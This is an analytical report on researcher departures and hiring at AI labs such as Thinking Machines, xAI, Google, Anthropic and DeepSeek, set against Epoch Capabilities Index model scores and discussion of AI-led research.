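Two weeks before Weng left, the company released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch. *Inkling* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters that uses 41 billion at a time. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admitted the model was not the best available and aimed it at businesses that want to adapt a model to their own needs. That aim fits the company's earlier product, Tinker, which customers use to train existing models further.

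Thinking Machines was still able to build a large model, Inkling, after losing its chief technology officer and two other co-founders. It is unclear how much of the work they had done before leaving, or whether Inkling would have been better or ready sooner if they had stayed.

Investors remained interested too. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks in September 2026 to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, more than three times the company's value after its seed round. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) cites a later figure of $5 billion to $6 billion for the amount to be raised. In November the company was seeking $5 billion at the same valuation, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, an automatically generated news brief.

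The departures may still have lowered the company's valuation. In late 2025, before Zoph left, it was discussing a valuation of $50 billion, but DoNews says those talks failed. A year later it was seeking a valuation a fifth lower, although Anthropic's value had risen by about half between May and November 2026. The company's slow start in selling products may also explain some of that gap.

### All eleven founders leave xAI

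Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers and engineers, several of them from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024 and Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. The other nine (82%) were still there after two years, a slightly higher retention rate than SignalFire found at Anthropic. All nine left over the following year.

Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, left xAI in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm, according to SentiSense's *All 11 xAI Founders Left, Elon Musk Rebuilds After Leadership Exodus*. The remaining eight left between January and March 2026. Greg Yang stepped down because of illness and became an informal adviser (DoNews' *xAI*). Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba announced within 24 hours of each other in February that they were leaving, and Ba reportedly left amid tension over demands to improve the models.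 Ross Nordeen left last, on 27 March (The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026), and later joined Anthropic, according to 新智元.

Seven of Musk's eleven co-founders left xAI in the eight weeks after SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it on 2 February. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, and xAI's shareholders received SpaceX shares. Because xAI made up a fifth of the combined company, a halving of its value would have reduced the value of a founder's shares by about 10%, compared with 50% before the merger. SpaceX was also preparing to list on the stock exchange, which it did in June. The merger therefore gave founders less financial reason to stay and improve Grok.

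It also came with a reorganisation, which may have mattered more. Musk wrote on 12 March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The Next Web argues that the problems must have been organisational, since xAI had plenty of money and one of the world's largest clusters of AI chips. That is plausible, but founders who have become very rich may also leave a well-run company.

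### What the exits cost xAI

The company, which became SpaceXAI in July and SpaceXSI in October, kept producing models. On 25 May, two months after the last founder left, Musk announced in a post, reproduced in PCWPlus' *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi*, that a Grok model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished training. The founders were fewer than 1% of a workforce of more than 1,200, and the company kept its code, data and chips. But Manuel Kroiss, who had led the first and largest stage of training, did not leave until March, so he may have helped prepare that model.

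Musk had admitted in March that xAI's coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The founders had been in charge while xAI built its tools, so their exits can't have caused the weakness. More likely, poor results led to some of the exits, either because Musk put pressure on the founders or because they were disappointed themselves.

Their absence may have made the weakness more expensive to fix. In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool (Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). That is more than four times what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI. But SpaceX was paying for more than replacements for the eleven people who left, because Cursor also came with products and customers, and Musk said its data had gone into the new Grok model. SpaceX might have bought Cursor even if all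 eleven had stayed.

SpaceX also agreed in May to give Anthropic the use of more than 220,000 AI chips, according to DoNews. SpaceX may have had more computing power than its remaining researchers could use well, or it may equally have wanted the income before its stock-market listing. The deal gave Anthropic, which had just hired one of xAI's founders, the use of some of the chips that had once attracted researchers to xAI.

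### Start-ups founded by people who left Google

Other founders left large companies to escape some of the constraints that Weng accepted again by returning to OpenAI. David Silver spent nearly 13 years at DeepMind before starting Ineffable Intelligence, which raised a $1.1 billion seed round at a $5.1 billion valuation, according to Nolan. If the valuation includes the new money, investors own about 22% of the company, which leaves Silver plenty of shares to offer recruits.

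Silver offered the title of "cofounder" to six people who joined Ineffable in September 2026, months after it was funded. At Thinking Machines, the co-founders were there near the beginning. Counts of founders lost are hard to compare across start-ups, because some give the title to early leaders and others only to the people who started the company. Ineffable was still assembling its leadership in September 2026, so its results are not yet much evidence about the team.

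Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI. Antonoglou had worked with Silver on AlphaGo, the system that beat the world's best Go players. In 2025 Reflection released Asimov, a tool that answers engineers' questions about a company's code, and raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion. It now rents computing power from SpaceXSI.

The newest of these companies is Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean founded with three colleagues from Google. Dean is its chief executive, though some newsletters wrongly reported that he had joined Anthropic. He announced its $1.2 billion seed round on 2 December. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026).

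Discovery Loop wants to automate research by having AI models propose experiments, write the code, run it, study the results and try again. It plans to run thousands of experiments at once and to start with research on machine learning itself. If that works, the company can use each improvement to speed up its later work.

Dean reports thousands of applications in the first 24 hours and more than 400 interviews in person. The company now has 43 people, including 39 recruits, or about one recruit for every ten interviews. That is strong organic recruitment, though it reflects Dean's fame as much as the company's prospects. He doesn't say how many of the recruits came from Google.

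The first results are difficult to judge. Dean says the company has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, but not how many produced a useful improvement. He also says its staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he does not name. A new company with few customers has an advantage in this comparison, because its engineers can change their code without breaking a product that millions of people use. A better test will be whether outside companies pay for what the system finds.

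### What a new lab lacks and what it can offer

Even a very large seed round buys little computing power compared with a frontier lab's. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion is about 0.2% of the $637 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing. The gap is much smaller per employee, at $28 million for Discovery Loop and $120 million for Anthropic, which helps explain why researchers still join such start-ups.

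Kahn and Goldman note that a new lab can use most of its chips for research because it has few customers to serve. Suppose an established lab has 500,000 chips and reserves 5% of them for open-ended experiments by 1,000 researchers, which gives each researcher 25. A new lab with 4,000 chips and 40 researchers can give each of them 100. Its researchers can run more small experiments, but they can't test their best idea in a training run that needs 50,000 chips. Nvidia's money would therefore be especially useful to Thinking Machines, particularly if it came with better access to chips.

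A new lab also has no model or internal software to build on. Within days of its launch, Discovery Loop's engineers began building their own systems for storing files, tracking changes to code and dividing work among chips. Dean and his co-founder Sanjay Ghemawat were unusually well prepared because they had built such systems at Google. Most founders would need longer, which would delay the research their recruits came to do.

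Shares in a new lab are riskier than shares in Anthropic, but they can grow much more. If Ineffable's value rose 28-fold, as Anthropic's share price has for the average option holder, the company would be worth about $143 billion, less than a tenth of Anthropic's value at listing. Such growth is possible, though unlikely for any particular start-up.

Freedom and a small team may appeal most to people who already have enough money. Neither Dean nor Silver needed a start-up to earn a good living. A start-up lets such people choose their research and colleagues, which a large lab may not do even if it raises its offer. But as a start-up grows and takes on customers, its founders have less time for research and may lose some of that freedom.

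A start-up can survive all of these weaknesses. Anthropic had them when former OpenAI employees founded it, and it kept most of its early recruits. But a lab that starts in 2026 has to keep its people while much richer companies, including Anthropic, try to hire them.

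## Comparing talent flows with model performance

Anthropic has gained staff faster than its rivals, and in November 2026 it released the model with the highest score on a prominent index of AI ability. The new staff may have produced that score, but some of them may have joined because Anthropic's models and shares were already doing well. A growing supply of chips could also have both improved the models and attracted more researchers.

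### How Epoch AI scores models

Any single test of AI models stops being useful after a few years, because all the good models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of general ability. The index can compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took both tests to establish which is harder.

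The calculation gives each model an ability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the results at once. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, one at 155 would score 73% and one at 170 would score 98%. A model at 174 would score 99%, so this test could hardly separate it from the model at 170, and Epoch AI would need a harder test.

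The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

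Gaps of two or three points mean little, partly because scores shift as new test results come in. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) later gave it 169. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models train them more heavily for well-known tests, which would inflate DeepSeek's scores. Google DeepMind funded and helped write the paper that describes the method, but Epoch AI owns the index, and Google's models don't lead it.

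### Scores and staff at six labs

The table gives the score of each lab's best model as of four dates. The first three columns of scores come from Epoch AI. The latest scores come from Epoch AI's newsletter and from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which puts OpenAI's newest model roughly level with Anthropic's. The last column repeats Zeki's ratios of arrivals to departures. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

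| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Mid-August 2026 | October–November 2026 | People joining for each one leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 134 | 150 | 162 | 174 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 143 | 155 | 162 | about 174 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Google | 135 | 153 | 157 | 166 | about 2 (July to September 2026) |
| Meta | 129 | 133 | 155 | – | 3 (2025) |
| xAI | 131 | 147 | 156 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 133 | 146 | 155 | – | – |

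From the end of February 2025 to November 2026, Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's scores each rose by between 30 and 32 points. Counting from the end of 2024, Anthropic gained about 40 points and the other two about 31 each, which seems to favour the lab that was best at gaining people. However, Anthropic's larger gain includes the jump in its best score to 142 when it released its first reasoning model in February 2025. OpenAI already had a strong reasoning model at the end of 2024.

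By Zeki's count, however, their research staffs have grown at very different rates since 2022, from 27% a year at DeepMind to 152% at Anthropic. Google has not fallen far behind, which suggests that faster staff growth does not lead directly to faster progress. But three labs are too few to rule out a weaker link, and Google started with many more researchers, so 27% growth may have added as many people there as 152% did at Anthropic.

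Labs don't publish their research headcount or computing power on a common basis, so the table can't include a column for either. The known totals for Anthropic (about 5,300) and xAI (more than 1,200) cover all employees, not just researchers. DeepSeek has listed 356 people as authors on its main papers, yet in August its best model had the same score as Meta's.

The labs' computing power doesn't match their models' ranking either. SemiAnalysis projected in July that Meta would end the year with more computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic, but Meta's best model was seven points behind the leader in August. xAI's best model was six points behind, although its parent company had enough chips to rent many of them to Anthropic.

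### Which came first

The order of events can partly help distinguish between the explanations. If new hires improve models, a lab's hiring should pick up before its scores rise, perhaps by a year. If good models and rising shares attract people, the scores or the share price should rise before hiring does. If computing power drives both hiring and model performance, new chips should come before both, and the labs that added the most chips should do best at both.

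Meta's recruits came before its better models, so they cannot have joined because its models were good. They began arriving in June 2025, soon after the disappointing Llama 4, and the first Muse model scored 153 the following April. The gap between Meta and the best available model fell from about 12 points to 6 in a year.

Some of Meta's 20-point gain probably didn't depend on the new hires. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with a score of 133. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which scored 140. It published the method in a paper that Meta's old team could also have read. If the method raised Meta's score by about the same 7 points, it accounts for roughly a third of the gain.

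The order is less clear at Anthropic. OpenAI had the top-scoring model for all of 2025 except about six weeks, when Google had it. Anthropic never led that year, yet its ratio of arrivals to departures was almost four times OpenAI's. Anthropic first took the lead in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led by less than a point. So people were not simply joining whichever lab topped the index, and Anthropic's best results came after the hiring, as we would expect if the new hires produced them.

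However, researchers may care about qualities other than general ability. Anthropic's Claude models have long been popular with programmers, and people who build AI models spend much of the day programming. A general score can hide such a strength. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering.

People also choose labs that they expect to succeed. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2025 because she expected its shares to rise sharply would have arrived before the success even if she contributed nothing to it. Hiring that precedes a lab's success therefore doesn't prove that the new staff caused it, especially when unlisted shares reward people for joining early.

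Google's losses in 2026 fit the second explanation better. Its Gemini 3 Pro led the index in November 2025, until OpenAI released a better model three weeks later. By June 2026 Google was eight points behind, and that month Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced that they were leaving. Staff who spoke to Nolan mentioned frustration with Google's position in AI. The weak results came before these departures, so the departures can't have caused them, although less famous people may have been leaving for some time.

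The supply of chips probably explains why scores rose everywhere. The amount of new AI computing power installed each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A lab whose share of the new chips held steady could still train much larger models each year. Chip supply explains the differences between labs less well, because Meta and xAI had plenty of chips when their models were behind.

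A shortage of chips can still hold back a good team. Thinking Machines drew much of its founding group from OpenAI, but its best model in July 2026 scored 150, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 a year earlier. A lack of chips is only one possible reason, because the model was also the company's first attempt and three co-founders had already left.

### Gemini 4 after the departures

Google's loss of famous researchers does not seem to have quickly harmed its models. It released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to everyone on 13 October. Mantell and Stewart put it at 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and three points behind the best models of the time. This was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Its previous model of this class, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 155 eight months earlier, so Google improved at a rate of about 18 points a year, faster than the frontier's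 usual 14.

Gemini 4 Carbon, another model in the family, did even better on a different index, coming first in late October on Artificial Analysis' revised Intelligence Index with 59 points (Linford, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests*). By mid-November it had 60 points but was behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested a third version, Gemini 4 Neon, on work such as chip design and finance, and called it an impressive improvement but "still overrated".

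These results are weak evidence of how well Google can do without the people who left, because those people were there for most of the work. Shazeer announced his move 15 weeks before partners received Gemini 4 Argon, and Jeff Dean left eight weeks before they received it. Developers settle a model's basic design before the main training run, which can take months, and then spend further months on reinforcement learning and safety tests. Google's next flagship was already running late when Dean left, so the project must have been well advanced.

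Google also kept the code the departing researchers wrote and what they had taught their colleagues, so any loss should grow slowly. Suppose Shazeer's ideas would have added one point to each new Gemini model. The first model without him would score one point lower than it would have with him, a difference too small to detect on this index. After four models, the loss might reach four points, but by then Google would have changed so much else that the cause would be hard to trace.

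More chips may have hidden some of the damage. Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026. Google rents some of these chips to customers, so its researchers don't get all of them.

A model's performance also depends on the lab's whole staff, and DeepMind was still gaining more people than it lost in the summer of 2026. But its share of research hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had fallen by more than half since 2022–23. During part of that decline, between the end of 2024 and November 2025, Google went from eight points behind the best model to first place. This rise is easier to explain if recruits take about two years to contribute fully than if hiring affects results quickly, because the people hired in 2022–23 would have been at their most useful in 2025. In that case,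 the effects of weaker hiring and of the 2026 departures would appear mainly in the models of 2027 and 2028.

### DeepSeek's researchers

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a lab that came close to the frontier without recruiting from American rivals. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston studied its staff in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), published by Stanford's Hoover Institution. They collected the publications, citations and past affiliations of the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's five main technical papers, according to their policy brief, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025).

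In a Hoover Institution study, Zegart and Johnston could identify the careers of 201 authors. Of these, 171 were working at Chinese institutions and 15 in the United States. More than half had never worked or studied outside China. Forty-nine had held an American affiliation at some point, and 63% of those had spent only one year in the United States.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering two more papers, on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models. The number of authors had grown to 356, even under a stricter rule for including people. Of the 271 whose affiliations were known, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. If the other 85 all had too, the share among all 356 would be 65%, and if none had, it would be 41%.

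DeepSeek's core researchers were more international than the rest. Zegart and Johnston identified a key team of 31 people who appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them had purely Chinese careers. The team was also well established, averaging more than 1,500 citations each in the first study, which counts against the popular idea that DeepSeek succeeded with unknown beginners. Their median citation count rose from about 700 to 1,200 in the following year, but partly because so many people cited DeepSeek's own papers.

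The key team had 31 members in both studies. If the definition was the same in both, these must be the same 31 people, because nobody new could have worked on the first five papers. That would be remarkable stability for a lab that became world-famous between the two studies. However, author lists are poor evidence on departures, since a paper can credit people who left after doing their share of the work. They also omit jobs that produced no publications, so a DeepSeek engineer who had spent two years at Google without publishing might count as having a purely Chinese career.

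An American affiliation doesn't imply experience at a frontier lab. The 80 authors who had an American affiliation were the most cited group in the update, with 4,108 citations on average, and most of them now work in China. DeepSeek benefited from American universities but had little need for the lateral hires that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta compete for, perhaps because it could learn many methods from published papers.

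DeepSeek has still fallen further behind. R1 was three points behind the best model in January 2025. In August 2026, the company's best model was seven points behind, at a level that OpenAI had reached eight months earlier. If DeepSeek tuned its models more closely to the tests, the real gap is larger. Loss of staff is an unlikely cause, because the number of authors grew by more than half and the core apparently stayed. A shortage of chips is more plausible. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States.

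Even so, DeepSeek was level with Meta in August, without Meta's chips or its hiring campaign.

### When AI leads part of the research

All these comparisons assume that people do the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised it. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so the exact level is uncertain, but a constant bias in those ratings could hardly have produced such a large rise in six months.

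One argument is that labs will soon need fewer people. If 1,000 researchers led all of a lab's work in February and AI led 26% of it in August, 740 researchers could have led the rest. If AI led 90%, 100 would be enough. A lab could then lose a large part of its staff without falling behind, and a small company such as Discovery Loop could attempt work that used to require hundreds of people. It would also make little sense to pay an engineer $10 million a year for tasks a model will soon be able to do.

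That calculation keeps the amount of research fixed. A lab racing its competitors would more likely keep all 1,000 people, who could then produce about 35% more research.

The opposing argument is that automation makes good judgement more valuable, because each decision directs more work. If two researchers each choose one experiment a week, and one chooses a useful experiment 60% of the time and the other 50%, the better researcher produces about five more useful results a year. If each directs AI agents that run 20 experiments a week, the difference grows to about 100 results a year. Bad choices would also waste more time on scarce chips. A lab might then pay even more for the better researcher while hiring fewer people to carry out the experiments.

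Some tests give this argument some support. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much background as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models did well at clearly defined coding and data analysis but fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret the results. Hong tested newer models in November, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The tests covered only a few tasks at one small organisation, and the leading labs have stronger models that they haven't released.

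The shortage of judgement may not last. Epoch AI's earlier trend projected a best score of about 168 in early November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, roughly five months ahead of that trend. One possible reason is that AI is speeding up research, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that one model is only one data point.

So far, labs have been paying for both AI and people. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring, while its research staff has also grown fast. Any fall in demand for staff is likely to affect new graduates first, as they used to get the simplest tasks.

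Automation could also reduce what people take with them when they leave. If an AI agent watches a training run and records every failed setting, much of the knowledge that an engineer once gained from experience stays in the lab's systems. She also loses access to the lab's unreleased models when she resigns. If those models let her do twice as much as she could with a rival's, the rival would get only half the output she had produced at her old lab, and she might be reluctant to move even for higher pay. Labs with the best internal models would then find it easier to keep their staff, whether or not those staff were the reason the models were good.
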